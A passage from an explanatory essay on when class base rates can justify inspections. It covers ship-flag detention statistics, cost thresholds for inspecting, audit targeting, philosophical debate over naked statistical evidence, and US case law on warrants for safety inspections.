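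The observed rate was 20%, so the estimate has fallen by almost half. Tanzania's falls only from 29% to 24%, because 50 imaginary inspections have less effect when added to 205 real ones. Shrinkage can also change the order of the flags. Tunisia's rate falls from 16% to 9% and Saint Kitts and Nevis's from 11% to 10%, so Tunisia now looks safer.

These results depend heavily on the prior. With the same average but only ten imaginary inspections, Viet Nam's estimate would be 17% instead of 12%. The number of imaginary inspections should reflect how much the flags' true rates differ. If the rates are nearly the same, estimates for flags with few inspections should stay close to the average, but the more the rates differ, the more each estimate should rely on the flag's own results. Beta(2, 48) is too strong for the worst flags. It implies that only about one flag in 4,000 has a true rate above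 20%, but Tanzania, Cameroon and Comoros all have observed rates above 20%, each with more than 100 inspections.

Company ratings have no such protection against small numbers. In the 2019 text, the Paris MoU rates a company on its ships' results over 36 months, with no minimum number of inspections. A company whose only inspection ended in a detention has a detention rate of 100%, so it gets a low or very low rating, which adds two points to the profile of every ship it runs.

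### Does every ship in the class carry the same risk?

Suppose we knew that Tanzania's rate was exactly 29%. Every Tanzanian ship could have a 29% chance of detention at each inspection, or 29% of the ships could always be detained and the rest never. Either way, for someone about to inspect a Tanzanian ship for the first time, with no other information, the probability of detention is 29%.

A ship that passes its first inspection still has a 29% chance of detention next time if all the ships carry equal risk, but it is safe if a few ships carry all the risk. Inspectors should then spend their time on the ships that failed. It's also worth looking for a feature that the bad ships share, such as their owner, since it would define a narrower class with a much higher rate.

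Repeated inspections of the same ships can show whether the risk is concentrated in a few ships or spread evenly. The Paris MoU bans ships from its ports after repeated detentions, and it imposed four such bans on Tanzanian ships between 2023 and 2025. These bans are weak evidence that a few ships cause much of the trouble, because some would occur even if every ship were equally risky. A ship with a 29% chance of detention at each of five independent inspections has about a 15% chance of at least three detentions. A better test would be to compare the next inspection results of ships that passed with those of ships that failed.

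If a few ships do account for most of the risk, the 205 inspections are also weaker evidence than they appear. The formula treats each inspection as a separate draw, but inspecting the same bad ship six times reveals little about the rest of the fleet.

### Ships that inspectors chose, and ships they never see

Inspectors visit risky ships more often, so the detention rate among inspections will usually be higher than the rate from inspecting the whole fleet once. For example, a hypothetical flag might have 100 ships, of which 20 are in poor condition and have a 30% chance of detention at any inspection, while the other 80 have a 2% chance. Inspecting every ship once would give a detention rate of 7.6% on average. If inspectors instead visited each poor ship six times and each good ship once over three years, they would make 200 inspections and about 38 detentions, a rate of 19%.

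The 19% is a fair prediction for the next ship that inspectors pick in the same way, but it is much too high for a ship picked at random from the register. Inspecting a random sample of ships would measure the fleet's rate directly.

The Paris MoU warns that some substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, and so escape inspection. The published rates therefore leave them out. If they are worse than the ships that do call, the rates understate the danger from ships at sea.

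A flag's rate can also differ between regions, because different ships call in each region and inspectors may apply different standards. Tokyo MoU's *Flag Performance List* covers inspections from 2022 to 2024 under the equivalent agreement for Asia and the Pacific. Inspectors there detained ships from Saint Kitts and Nevis in 17 of 63 inspections, or 27%, compared with 11% in the Paris region. Sierra Leone's rate was 13% in the Tokyo region, where it was in the lowest performance group, and 6% in the Paris region, where it is on the grey list. A port that used the other region's figures could badly misjudge both flags.

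### Changing the class without changing the ship

An owner can change a ship's flag, unlike a boiler's model. Moving the fifteen-year-old bulk carrier from Tanzania's flag to Panama's would lower its score from five points to three and make its next inspection due after twelve months instead of six, without changing the ship's condition. Reflagging also changes which ships make up each class. If the worst ships leave a blacklisted flag, its past rate will be too high for the ships that remain, and the past rate of the flag they join will be too low until it reflects new inspections.

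Information about the individual ship guards against this. The ship's own detentions still count towards its profile, and its company's rating doesn't depend on the flag. A change of flag or owner doesn't lift a ban either, according to the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2025* (2025).

Fraud is harder to deal with. If a ship flies the flag of a country that never registered it, that country's detention rate is no guide to the ship's condition, however many inspections the rate is based on. MarineLink's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that a growing number of ships operate with fraudulent registrations and certificates, and that the Paris MoU's committee decided in May 2026 to develop guidance for handling suspected cases. Under the 2019 text, inspectors must board any ship they cannot identify in their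 database, regardless of when it was last inspected.

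## How common must the hazard be before an inspection is worth its cost?

The points in a ship's risk profile rank it for inspection, but they don't show whether inspecting it is worth the cost. Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, showed that a test is worth doing only if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. The doctor should leave the patient untreated if the probability is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the higher one.

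The same calculation works for boilers. An owner can leave the boiler alone, replace the valve without looking, or call the fitter and replace the valve only if the detector gives an alarm. Suppose that a leaking valve nobody replaces does £20,000 of harm (L). This is an average over the many leaks that do nothing and the few that cause an explosion. A new valve costs £400 (R) and the fitter's visit £100 (C). These costs are invented. The base rate (p) is 2%, and the detector has its original sensitivity (s) of 90% and false-alarm rate (f) of 5%. The average cost of each option is then:

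- Leave it alone: pL = £400
- Repair without looking: R = £400
- Inspect: C + [ps + (1 − p)f]R + p(1 − s)L = £100 + £26.80 + £40 = £166.80

Inspecting all 1,000 boilers costs £100,000 for visits, £26,800 for 67 new valves fitted after true and false alarms, and £40,000 for the harm from two leaks the detector misses.

To find the lower threshold, we set the cost of inspecting equal to pL and solve for p:

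p = (C + fR) ÷ [sL − (s − f)R] = 120 ÷ 17,660 ≈ 0.7%

Setting the cost of inspecting equal to R gives the upper threshold:

p = [(1 − f)R − C] ÷ [(s − f)R + (1 − s)L] = 280 ÷ 2,340 ≈ 12%

Inspection is the cheapest option between 0.7% and 12%, as the table shows for a few base rates.

| Base rate | Leave alone | Repair without looking | Inspect | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | £100 | £400 | £131.70 | Leave alone |
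| 1% | £200 | £400 | £143.40 | Inspect |
| 2% | £400 | £400 | £166.80 | Inspect |
| 6% | £1,200 | £400 | £260.40 | Inspect |
| 20% | £4,000 | £400 | £588.00 | Repair |

### An inspection has to be able to change the decision

Without an inspection, replacing the valve is better than leaving the boiler alone if the chance of a leak exceeds R ÷ L, which is 2%. An inspection helps only if its result can move the probability from one side of 2% to the other. At a base rate of 20%, a clean result still leaves a 2.6% chance of a leak, so the owner should replace the valve whatever the detector shows. If the base rate is 0.05%, the chance of a leak is only 0.9% even after an alarm, so the owner should leave the boiler alone either way.

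An inspection's result can change the decision if the base rate is between about 0.1% and 16%. With the £100 fee included, the inspection is worth its cost only between 0.7% and 12%. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, derive the wider range for medical tests and add that a test may not be worth its cost near the lower end.

Even a free test can do more harm than good. Doctors can check for a blood clot in the lungs with a simple blood test called a D-dimer, but a positive result commits them to a CT scan, which has its own risks. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* cites a calculation, made with Pauker and Kassirer's method, that patients with less than a 1.8% chance of a clot should not have the blood test, because the scan's risks would outweigh its benefits.

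The value of information is how much an inspection lowers the average cost of the best decision, before subtracting the inspection's fee. At a base rate of 2%, the best decision costs £400 on average without an inspection and £66.80 with a free one, so the information is worth £333.20. Subtracting the £100 fee leaves a net benefit of £233.20.

This is the largest net benefit at any base rate, because the other two options tie at 2% and inspection loses some of its advantage on either side. If the base rate falls to 1%, leaving the boiler alone becomes £200 cheaper but inspecting only £23.40 cheaper. If it rises to 3%, repairing still costs £400 but inspecting costs £23.40 more. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove a general version of this result. Information is most valuable to someone who is undecided between the best options, and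 worthless if no possible result would change the choice. In the boiler example, a visit that costs more than £333.20 is not worthwhile at any base rate.

People often put the break-even point far from where calculations put it. De Rooij and colleagues report that most doctors say they would not treat a patient for tuberculosis if the probability were below 20% to 50%, whereas calculations put the threshold at 2% to 3%. One explanation they offer is that doctors give more weight to a death caused by needless treatment than to one caused by the disease. Inspectors who feel the same way about needless repairs would also set their thresholds higher than a calculation based on money alone would.

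The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are fixed. Many detectors give a reading on a scale, and both rates depend on the level chosen to count as an alarm. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that treating the rates as fixed makes the range of base rates that justify testing too narrow, because the best alarm level depends on the base rate.

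The value of an inspection can depend heavily on the choice of alarm level. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (Bismut and Straub, 2021) gives an example in which a concrete structure has a 5% chance of corroded steel inside. A repair costs €5 million, and leaving corrosion alone costs €50 million. Without an inspection, the owner's best choice is to do nothing, at an average cost of €2.5 million. An electrical test lowers this to €1.4 million at the best alarm level, but only to €1.9 million at a level recommended in earlier work. The test is therefore worth either €1.1 million or €0.6 million, before subtracting its own cost.

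### Rare hazards and invented harms

If a leak did £200,000 of harm instead of £20,000, inspection would be worthwhile from a base rate of about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,500. The lower threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the harm, so a rare hazard can justify an inspection if it is harmful enough. The upper threshold also falls, to about 1.4%, so at a base rate of 2% the owner should now replace the valve without inspecting it.

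The same shift appears in medicine. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which doctors decided what to do for hypothetical HIV patients who might have tuberculosis. The researchers inferred from these decisions how the doctors weighed the harms, then calculated when a particular test would be useful. For stable hospital patients, the test was useful when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For unstable patients, who could die if left untreated, the range was 0.08% to 23%.

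When the harm is large and the inspection is cheap, a rough idea of the base rate is enough. The FAA's first visual check of a 737 MAX costs $85. Suppose, using invented figures, that an undetected crack does $1 million of harm on average and the check finds 90% of cracks. Ignoring false alarms, the check would save more than it costs at any base rate above about 1 in 10,000. This helps explain why the FAA could reasonably order inspections without estimating a percentage.

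But anyone who can choose L freely can justify inspecting anything. Even if only one boiler in a million leaked, a harm of about £133 million would make a visit worthwhile, and an inspector could always imagine a disaster that large. L is the average harm per leak, so if a disaster follows one leak in a thousand, it should add only a thousandth of its cost to L, not the full cost.

An exaggerated L also tends to justify more than an inspection. At a base rate of 2%, inspection is the cheapest option if L is between about £7,000 and £137,000. Above that range, it is cheapest to replace every valve without looking. An inspector who claims that a leak does £1 million of harm on average, but asks only to look, either doesn't believe the figure or has some reason to think a repair would cost much more than £400. Stating this range is more useful than defending one value of L, since people who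 disagree about whether a leak does £10,000 or £100,000 of harm can still agree on the inspection.

### What to inspect first on a limited budget

Suppose the fitter has time for only 200 visits, and boilers he doesn't visit stay as they are. As before, 6% of the 200 boilers from March leak and 1% of the others do. Suppose also that 200 of the others heat blocks of flats, where a leak does ten times as much harm. A visit to a March boiler lowers the average cost from £1,200 to £260.40, a net benefit of £939.60. A visit to a block of flats lowers the average cost from £2,000 to £323.40, a net benefit of £1,676.60.

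The fitter should therefore visit the flats, although he will find about two leaks there compared with about 11 among the March boilers. If he ranked by probability, he would choose the wrong houses. But if each block took twice as long to inspect, an hour there would save less than £840, and he should start with the March boilers. When the budget is limited, inspectors should rank objects by net benefit per hour, per pound, or per unit of whatever else is scarce.

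Without such a ranking, inspectors may both check low-risk objects and skip high-risk ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found that doctors looking for heart attacks tested patients whose risk was predictably low and failed to test others whose risk was predictably high.

How a tax agency ranks taxpayers affects whom it audits and how much money it recovers. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used statistical models since the 1970s to predict which taxpayers are most likely to have misreported what they owe. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used about 72,000 random audits to compare ways of choosing 0.644% of taxpayers for audit. Replacing simple models of the probability of misreporting with more accurate ones shifted audits further towards people on low and middle incomes. When they instead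 predicted the amount of unreported tax, audits shifted towards people on high incomes and recovered significantly more money.

When they then ranked taxpayers by return on the IRS's spending, the audits fell almost entirely on people with lower incomes, whom the IRS can audit cheaply by post. By contrast, *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra dollar spent auditing the top 10% of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. Both figures include the extra tax people pay in later years.

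Part of the difference may come from what each group counted as a cost, and a ranking by net benefit depends on that choice. Black and colleagues counted the auditor's time on each case. Boning and colleagues also counted management, rent and other overheads, and found that wages for time spent on enforcement were only 19% of the cost of an in-person audit. Black and colleagues also used a model to pick the most profitable cases, whereas Boning and colleagues studied audits the IRS had carried out.

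### Why this boiler?

Suppose the fitter knows only that 2% of the 1,000 boilers leak. A visit to the house from the first section has a net benefit of £233.20, but so does a visit to any of the other 999 houses. If the fitter has time for only 200 visits, all 200 are worth making, but the base rate gives no reason to choose this house over any other.

The most important limit on using a class rate to single out one object is that the rate doesn't justify choosing that object over others in the class. The fitter might pick the house because he dislikes its owner, and his visit would still have the same 2% chance of finding a leak. Neither the calculation beforehand nor his hit rate afterwards would reveal the grudge. His choice is wrong because he treats like cases differently. Black and colleagues call treating like individuals alike "horizontal equity", and the cost formulas don't require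 it.

To choose this house fairly, the fitter needs a rota, a lottery, or a further difference between this house and the others. That difference could be a higher risk, as with the March boilers, a greater harm, as in the flats, or a lower cost, as when the house is next door to one he is already visiting. Each of these changes the net benefit of inspecting every boiler with the same feature, not only this one. But always choosing the cheapest visits can put the whole burden on one group, such as people near the depot or taxpayers the IRS can audit by post.

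A rota reaches every boiler eventually, so it suits a hazard that can wait. A lottery gives every owner the same chance of a visit, and nobody can predict the result. It also produces a random sample, so after the first 50 visits the fitter can better judge whether the base rate is really 2% and whether to continue. The calculation for a single boiler leaves out this benefit. With either method, someone has to fix the rules in advance, because otherwise the fitter could choose this house himself by redrawing the lottery until it comes up.

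### Who counts the owner's costs?

A visit costs more than the £100 fee if the owner has to stay at home to let the fitter in. If the owner loses £80 of earnings (also an invented figure), C is £180, and inspection is the cheapest option only when the chance of a leak is between about 1.1% and 8.5%. For a boiler with a 1% chance of leaking, inspecting would cost £223.40 on average, compared with £200 for leaving it alone. If the fitter's employer decides and counts only its own expenses, it will inspect the 1% boilers even though the visits cost more than they save.

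Owners who decide for themselves can make the opposite mistake. Suppose half the harm from a leak falls on the neighbours. At a base rate of 2%, an owner who pays the full £180 and ignores the neighbours would not inspect, because inspecting would cost the owner £226.80 and doing nothing would cost £200. The total cost to everyone, however, is £246.80 with an inspection and £400 without one. Whoever decides should therefore include costs that fall on other people.

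Agencies can estimate such costs. Black and colleagues counted only what audits cost the IRS, though they note that poor families may depend on a tax refund for rent or car repairs and suffer if an audit delays it. Boning and colleagues included what taxpayers would pay to avoid an audit, which covers both the money they lose and the hassle. By this measure, raising a dollar through more audits costs taxpayers $1.13 between the 90th and 99th percentiles of income, and $1.40 between the 20th and 30th.

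The time an audit takes from honest taxpayers counts as a burden even if collecting tax that people already owed does not. So does the inconvenience of the boiler visits, which falls almost entirely on the owners of the 980 boilers with sound valves. The law may limit what an inspector can impose on these owners even when the total benefit exceeds the total cost.

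## Why can a statistic support an inspection when it cannot support a verdict?

The cost formulas can be used to compare any actions, including penalties. If fining the owner of a leaking boiler does some good and fining the owner of a sound one does some harm, then fining every owner in the class comes out as the better choice once the base rate is high enough. Most people reject that conclusion, although they accept the same reasoning as grounds for an inspection. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about why a frequency is not enough for proof, and their answers help to show whether inspections are different.

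Roush, in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, adapts an example from the legal scholar Charles Nesson. A camera records 24 of the 25 prisoners in an exercise yard attacking a guard while the other stands apart. They all face away from the camera, have similar builds, and wear the same uniform with their hoods up. The guard could not identify anyone, and none of the prisoners will talk. Each prisoner is therefore 96% likely to be guilty. Roush thinks a prosecutor would be unlikely to charge any of them, because a defence lawyer could point out that the client might be the one who stood apart.

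The 96% is naked statistical evidence, meaning a frequency offered as the only evidence about one member of a class. Many people would convict on eyewitness and forensic evidence that made guilt only 95% likely, so the trouble isn't that 96% is too low. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of a bus accident. In one, a witness who is right 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts readily accept the testimony and usually reject the market share, although the risk of error is 30% in both cases.

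### What does the 96% lack?

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that proof must have a causal link to the fact it proves. If a bus was blue, its colour caused the witness to say so, but it didn't cause one company to own 70% of the buses. Enoch and Fisher (2013), in *Statistical Evidence*, object that courts sometimes hear expert evidence about mathematics, and mathematical truths arguably don't cause anything. They also imagine a stadium where nobody bought a ticket. That 100% frequency seems enough to convict anyone found inside, even without a causal link. Thomson makes an exception for certainty, which Enoch and Fisher consider ad hoc.

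Enoch and colleagues instead ask whether we would still have held the belief if it had been false. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets and hasn't heard the result can be almost certain of having lost, but doesn't seem to know it. Someone who holds one of a thousand tickets and sees other winning numbers in the newspaper does seem to know, even if the chance of having won, allowing for misprints, is again one in a million. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its numbers, whereas the odds of the lottery would have been the same. Similarly, if the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still own 70% of the buses.

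Philosophers call a belief that passes this test "sensitive". (The sensitivity of an inspection is something else.)

Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, argues that the test excludes some evidence that can support a verdict and admits some that cannot. A witness with a grudge might have named Blue Bus whatever she saw. Her evidence fails the test, but a court that doesn't know about the grudge can properly rely on it. Smith also describes a riot in which 100 people carry televisions out of a shop and only one has paid. The police stop Joe, who is carrying one of them. If Joe stole it on impulse, he would otherwise have left with nothing, and there would be no evidence against him. The evidence therefore passes the test, but a 99% chance of guilt still seems too little to convict him. If Joe is the one who paid, the same evidence fails, so a court would have to know whether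 he was guilty before it could apply the test.

Smith asks which mistakes would need explaining. If the witness names Blue Bus and is wrong, something must have misled her or made her lie. If 90% of the buses are blue and this one wasn't, there is nothing to explain. Smith says that evidence gives a claim "normic support" when, given that evidence, the claim's being false would need more explanation than its being true. He proposes that no court should find against a defendant without such support.

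Smith's proposal would rule out convicting someone on a DNA match alone, however unlikely a chance match is, because an innocent person's matching by chance would need no special explanation. This is awkward because police sometimes identify a suspect only by running a sample from the crime scene through a database, and some courts have convicted on little more than the match. Smith leaves open whether this conflict counts against the convictions or against his standard.

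Other philosophers, including Sarah Moss and Clayton Littlejohn, hold that a verdict requires knowledge. On this view, the 96% is not enough for knowledge, and neither are the lottery odds. Roush objects that those who treat knowledge as a basic concept, as Littlejohn does, cannot break it into parts and so cannot explain the harm of convicting without it.

Enoch and colleagues doubt that knowledge should matter to the law at all. They ask whether people would rather their children live under a legal system that convicts only on knowledge or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism.

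One argument for courts to distrust statistics concerns incentives. Suppose that 98% of the people in a stadium are gatecrashers, and that courts convict on this figure. A man deciding whether to buy a ticket will be convicted if he goes in, whether or not he buys one, so the law gives him no reason to pay. If courts wait for evidence such as a video of him climbing the fence, his punishment depends on what he does.

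### Is the reluctance a mistake?

Some scholars, including Daniel Shaviro and Jonathan Koehler, whom Enoch and Fisher cite, think courts should accept the statistics. They say a court should find for the side more likely to be right, and should worry about how large the risk of error is rather than how obvious the evidence makes that risk.

The philosopher David Papineau would also let courts convict on statistics. He argues that any system that convicts anyone will convict some innocent people, so courts should assign a value to each outcome and choose the verdict with the highest average value. Roush illustrates this with invented values of 1 for convicting a guilty prisoner, −1 for freeing a guilty one, 0 for freeing an innocent one and −20 for convicting an innocent one. With a 96% chance of guilt, convicting is worth 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16 on average, and acquitting is worth −0.96.

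Roush replies using the two numbers that describe an inspection, its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. Suppose we treat the frequency as a test that returns "guilty" for any prisoner from a group with a guilt rate above 95%. The test returns "guilty" for all 24 attackers, so its sensitivity is 100%, but it also does so for the prisoner who stood apart, so its false-alarm rate is 100% too. The gas detector's alarm multiplied the odds of a leak by 18, but this test's result is equally likely for guilty and innocent prisoners, so it leaves the odds of guilt unchanged.

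Roush accepts that the video makes guilt more probable. Learning that 24 of the 25 took part raises each prisoner's probability of guilt to 96%. But the figure is the same for all 25, so it cannot help a court tell the innocent prisoner from the others.

Roush argues that the 4% chance of convicting an innocent person in Papineau's calculation applies only if the defendants are representative of the group. Suppose that 100 people attend a concert, 40 of them with tickets, and the organisers sue 45 of them. Each defendant is 60% likely to have gatecrashed, which is enough for a civil court that asks only what is more likely than not. But 40 of the 45 could be ticket-holders, in which case 89% of the judgments would be wrong. In criminal cases the prosecution chooses whom to charge, so a court that convicts on a frequency relies on prosecutors to protect the innocent. It also gives prosecutors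 no reason to look for better evidence.

If someone picked the defendant by lot, the risk really would be 4%, and the worry about prosecutors would disappear. But an innocent defendant would still have no chance of acquittal. Roush and Papineau disagree mainly about whether that is a wrong in itself when the average result is good.

### A detector that makes more mistakes

The philosopher Jonathan Adler devised a case that compares a frequency directly with an inspection, and Roush works out the numbers. A factory makes widgets, of which 1 in 1,000 is defective. One worker checks each widget with a detector that is wrong 3 times in 1,000, for defective and sound widgets alike. Another worker ignores his detector and approves everything. When the manager threatens his job, he replies that his method is wrong only once in 1,000 widgets. For a million widgets, the results on average are:

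| | Approving everything | Using the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Defective widgets approved | 1,000 | 3 |
| Defective widgets rejected | 0 | 997 |
| Sound widgets approved | 999,000 | 996,003 |
| Sound widgets rejected | 0 | 2,997 |
| Total mistakes | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The detector makes three times as many mistakes, but it lets far fewer defective widgets reach customers. Roush thinks the better method depends on the product. If the widgets are can openers, the factory may not want to throw away 2,997 good ones to catch 997 bad ones, but it probably should if they are masks that protect health workers from infection.

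The detector also keeps working when the base rate changes. Suppose half the widgets in a batch of 10,000 are defective. The worker who approves everything is now wrong 5,000 times, while the detector is wrong about 30 times.

About three in four of the rejected widgets are sound (2,997 of 3,994). A rejection multiplies the odds that a widget is defective by about 332, but those odds start at 1 to 999, so they rise only to about 1 to 3. The factory should therefore test the rejected widgets again. A second detector of the same quality, with independent errors, would reject about 994 of the 997 defective widgets and only 9 of the sound ones. With fewer than 4,000 extra tests, the factory could save almost all the sound widgets and let through only three more defective ones.

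### Does an inspection escape the objection?

A fitter who inspects a boiler because 2% of boilers like it leak isn't claiming that this one leaks. The objections to the 96% figure are to treating guilt as established. Smith allows that one could justifiably believe that Joe very likely stole the television, as long as one doesn't conclude that he did. An inspection requires only a belief about likelihood. Enoch and colleagues note that a deli's poor record can justify avoiding its sandwiches, and they suggest that relying on statistics to allocate resources or take precautions may not even seem suspicious.

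A reading gives the fitter the kind of evidence that the frequency could not provide. A leak causes the detector to sound, as Thomson requires. If the valve were sound, the detector would probably have stayed silent. A false alarm would usually have an explanation, such as paint fumes in the cupboard. The alarm also multiplies the odds of a leak by 18 instead of 1.

Inspecting every owner's valve also creates a better incentive than fining every owner of the model would. Replacing the valve would not prevent the visit or the fine, since both depend on the model. But a new valve will probably pass the inspection, so an owner who expects the fitter to visit has a reason to install one.

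This defence works only if what happens next depends on the inspection's result. Suppose that in the prison case, a witness who is right about any given prisoner 95% of the time says that this prisoner stood apart. Her statement divides the odds of guilt by 19, from 24 to 1 to 24 to 19. The prisoner is still 56% likely to be guilty, although the only evidence about him in particular is in his favour. Similarly, inspectors who expect almost everything in a class to be faulty may dismiss a clean result as a miss. They may even be right that the object is probably faulty, but if they then impose a penalty, it rests on the class rate. They should look again or use a better test. In the prison case, a second, equally reliable witness who independently cleared the prisoner would reduce the probability of guilt to about 6%.

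### The burden of an inspection

The decision to inspect still comes before there is any evidence about the particular boiler, and most visits burden owners of sound boilers. The class rate flags every sound boiler in the class, so its false-alarm rate is 100%, like that of the test in the prison case. Inspecting first can make a later penalty fair, but owners are still selected whether or not their boilers leak. A visit is therefore acceptable only if owners of sound boilers can fairly be asked to bear it.

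The weight of that burden depends partly on who the subjects are and why they were picked. In *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions*, Bolinger (2019) asks whether crime statistics about a demographic group can help justify using force against a member whom someone believes to be an attacker. She discusses only self-defence between individuals, but several of her arguments also apply to inspections.

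Some objections to judging individuals by statistics are about accuracy. Men commit nearly 80% of violent crimes in the United States, but Bolinger calculates that even if every such crime in 2015 had a different male perpetrator, only about 0.6% of men would have committed one. An inspector who learns that most leaking boilers are of one model could likewise wrongly conclude that most boilers of that model leak.

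She also warns against counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a fleet consists of nine minivans and a motorcycle, so 90% of its vehicles are very safe. Someone who can see the motorcycle should not think it safer than other motorcycles because of its fleet. The ships' risk profile counts age twice, which is a similar mistake.

Bolinger's moral argument is about mistakes that follow a pattern. If strangers treat a man's race, sex and build as signs of danger, he faces the same mistake in hotels, in shops and when hailing a cab, and the repeated risk restricts how he can live. The better the statistic predicts violence, the more it exposes innocent members of the group to such mistakes. Bolinger therefore expects this added wrong to match or outweigh anything the statistic contributes to the case for using force, though she measures neither. Her conclusion is most convincing where a mistake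 means serious injury or death, as in her own cases. It is less convincing for a short visit from a fitter, although many such visits to the same people can become a serious burden.

She makes an exception for groups such as violent gangs. Gang members choose to join, and someone who wears the gang's jacket tells others that he belongs, so he has less reason to complain if they think he is dangerous.

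### Treating people as individuals

Some philosophers object to any decision that treats a person merely as a member of a group. According to Bolinger, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that people have a right to be judged on all the relevant evidence that is reasonably available, which rules out relying on statistics alone. This right seems to favour inspections over verdicts, since an inspection provides evidence about the individual. But it also requires inspectors to use the evidence they can get without a visit. If the owner can show a receipt for a new valve, the fitter should look at it before insisting on coming in.

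A stronger version of the objection is that relying on statistics denies people's autonomy by treating members of a group as if they were bound to act alike. Enoch and Fisher reply that using a frequency as evidence of what someone did doesn't imply that the person had no choice.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), is known for the broader reply that all evidence relies on generalisation. Of every 100 buses that the witness identifies as Blue Bus buses, about 30 belong to other companies, so a court that believes her is also relying on a frequency. The fitter trusts his gas detector because similar detectors have worked before. Smith quotes another legal scholar, Laurence Tribe, who wrote that "all factual evidence is ultimately 'statistical'".

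If so, nobody can claim a right to be judged without generalisations. But some generalisations are better than others at telling cases apart. The witness's reliability depends on how well she distinguishes one bus from another, so her testimony could have cleared the company, whereas the market share would be the same whichever bus was involved. The reply also does not address Bolinger's complaint that the mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people.

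### Aircraft, firms and persons

An aircraft has no claim to individual treatment. When the FAA grounded 109 MD-11s after one crash, it imposed costs on airlines but accused nobody. With objects, a class rate can even justify a remedy without an inspection. In the boiler example, replacing every valve without inspecting it was the cheapest option once the base rate exceeded about 12%. The owners of sound boilers might resent the expense, but replacing their valves doesn't judge them guilty of anything.

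Firms fall between objects and people. People object to holding the Blue Bus company liable because of its market share, so the objection to statistical verdicts doesn't depend on the defendant being a person. Enoch and Fisher use the same case to argue that respect for autonomy cannot explain the objection. A firm has a much weaker complaint about an inspection, particularly when it chose the feature that puts it in the class. A shipowner who registers under Tanzania's flag could have registered elsewhere. But a shipowner doesn't signal poor maintenance by choosing a flag in the way that someone signals violence by wearing a gang jacket, and the owner of a one-person firm can suffer from an inspection much as a private individual would.

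All of these objections apply in the case of people. An inspector who chooses homes by the occupants' ethnicity uses a feature they didn't choose and cannot change, and may inspect the same innocent families repeatedly. The boiler's age is a better basis because it is plausibly connected to leaks and the owner can replace an old boiler. But if old boilers are mostly in poor neighbourhoods, the visits will still be concentrated there, so the inspector needs to check who receives them.

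## What does the law ask for before an inspector may enter?

Even a fair and worthwhile inspection needs legal authority if the owner refuses entry. In the United States, the main limit on that authority is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and lets judges issue search warrants only on "probable cause". When police investigate a crime, courts generally take this to require individualised suspicion, which means grounds that concern the particular person or place, so a base rate alone is not enough. For safety inspections, however, the courts have accepted facts about a class as grounds since 1967.

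### Housing inspections

In November 1963, a San Francisco housing inspector came to an apartment building for its annual inspection. The manager told him that a tenant, Camara, was living in the back of his ground-floor premises, which the inspector believed the building's permit did not allow. Camara refused three times to let inspectors in without a warrant. The city charged him with refusing a lawful inspection, for which he could have gone to jail.

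In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a tenant had a right to insist on a warrant before an inspector entered his home. Without one, he couldn't tell whether the law called for the inspection, what its limits were, or whether the inspector had authority to make it. He could challenge the inspection only by refusing it and risking a conviction.

Camara also argued that a judge should issue a warrant only if the inspector had reason to believe that his particular dwelling broke the housing code. The Court disagreed, contrasting housing inspections with criminal searches. Police looking for stolen goods may not search a whole city in the hope of finding them, so they need reason to believe the goods are in a particular dwelling. A housing code is meant to make every building safe, and the Court accepted that only periodic inspections of all buildings could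 achieve this, because problems such as faulty wiring can't be seen from the street and the tenant may not know about them.

A judge can therefore issue the warrant if the dwelling meets reasonable standards for inspecting an area. Those standards may depend on the time since the last inspection, the type of building, or the condition of the whole neighbourhood. Each of these puts the dwelling in a class, and the inspector needs no specific knowledge of the dwelling's condition. The Court reached this result by weighing the need for the inspection against the intrusion, much as in the cost formulas, but it set no minimum base rate.

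Justice Clark dissented in this case and in a companion case about business premises, *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). He thought judges would rubber-stamp the new warrants and feared that many more people would refuse inspections. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, occupants turned inspectors away on 2,540 of 16,171 visits. Inspectors found 4,515 hazardous conditions in the homes they did enter, so Clark estimated that the homes they could not enter contained about 840. This direct inference assumes that homes whose occupants refuse are as hazardous as those whose occupants agree. Clark also thought people refuse because they fear a repair bill. If so, the true number was probably higher.

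The majority replied to the charge of rubber-stamping that a judge can check whether a dwelling falls within an inspection programme, and whether the inspector stays within its limits, without deciding whether the city was wise to start the programme. But this also means the warrant gives a tenant little protection against a badly designed programme.

### Businesses and the neutral plan

In *See*, the owner of a locked Seattle warehouse refused entry to a fire inspector who was checking buildings across the city. The Supreme Court held that businesses, like tenants, can insist on a warrant. It added that inspectors may reasonably enter business premises in many more situations than private homes.

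Eleven years later, the Court explained what a warrant to inspect a business requires. An OSHA inspector had asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical firm in Pocatello, Idaho. The firm's president asked whether anyone had complained, and sent the inspector away after hearing that no one had and that the firm had simply come up in the agency's selection process.

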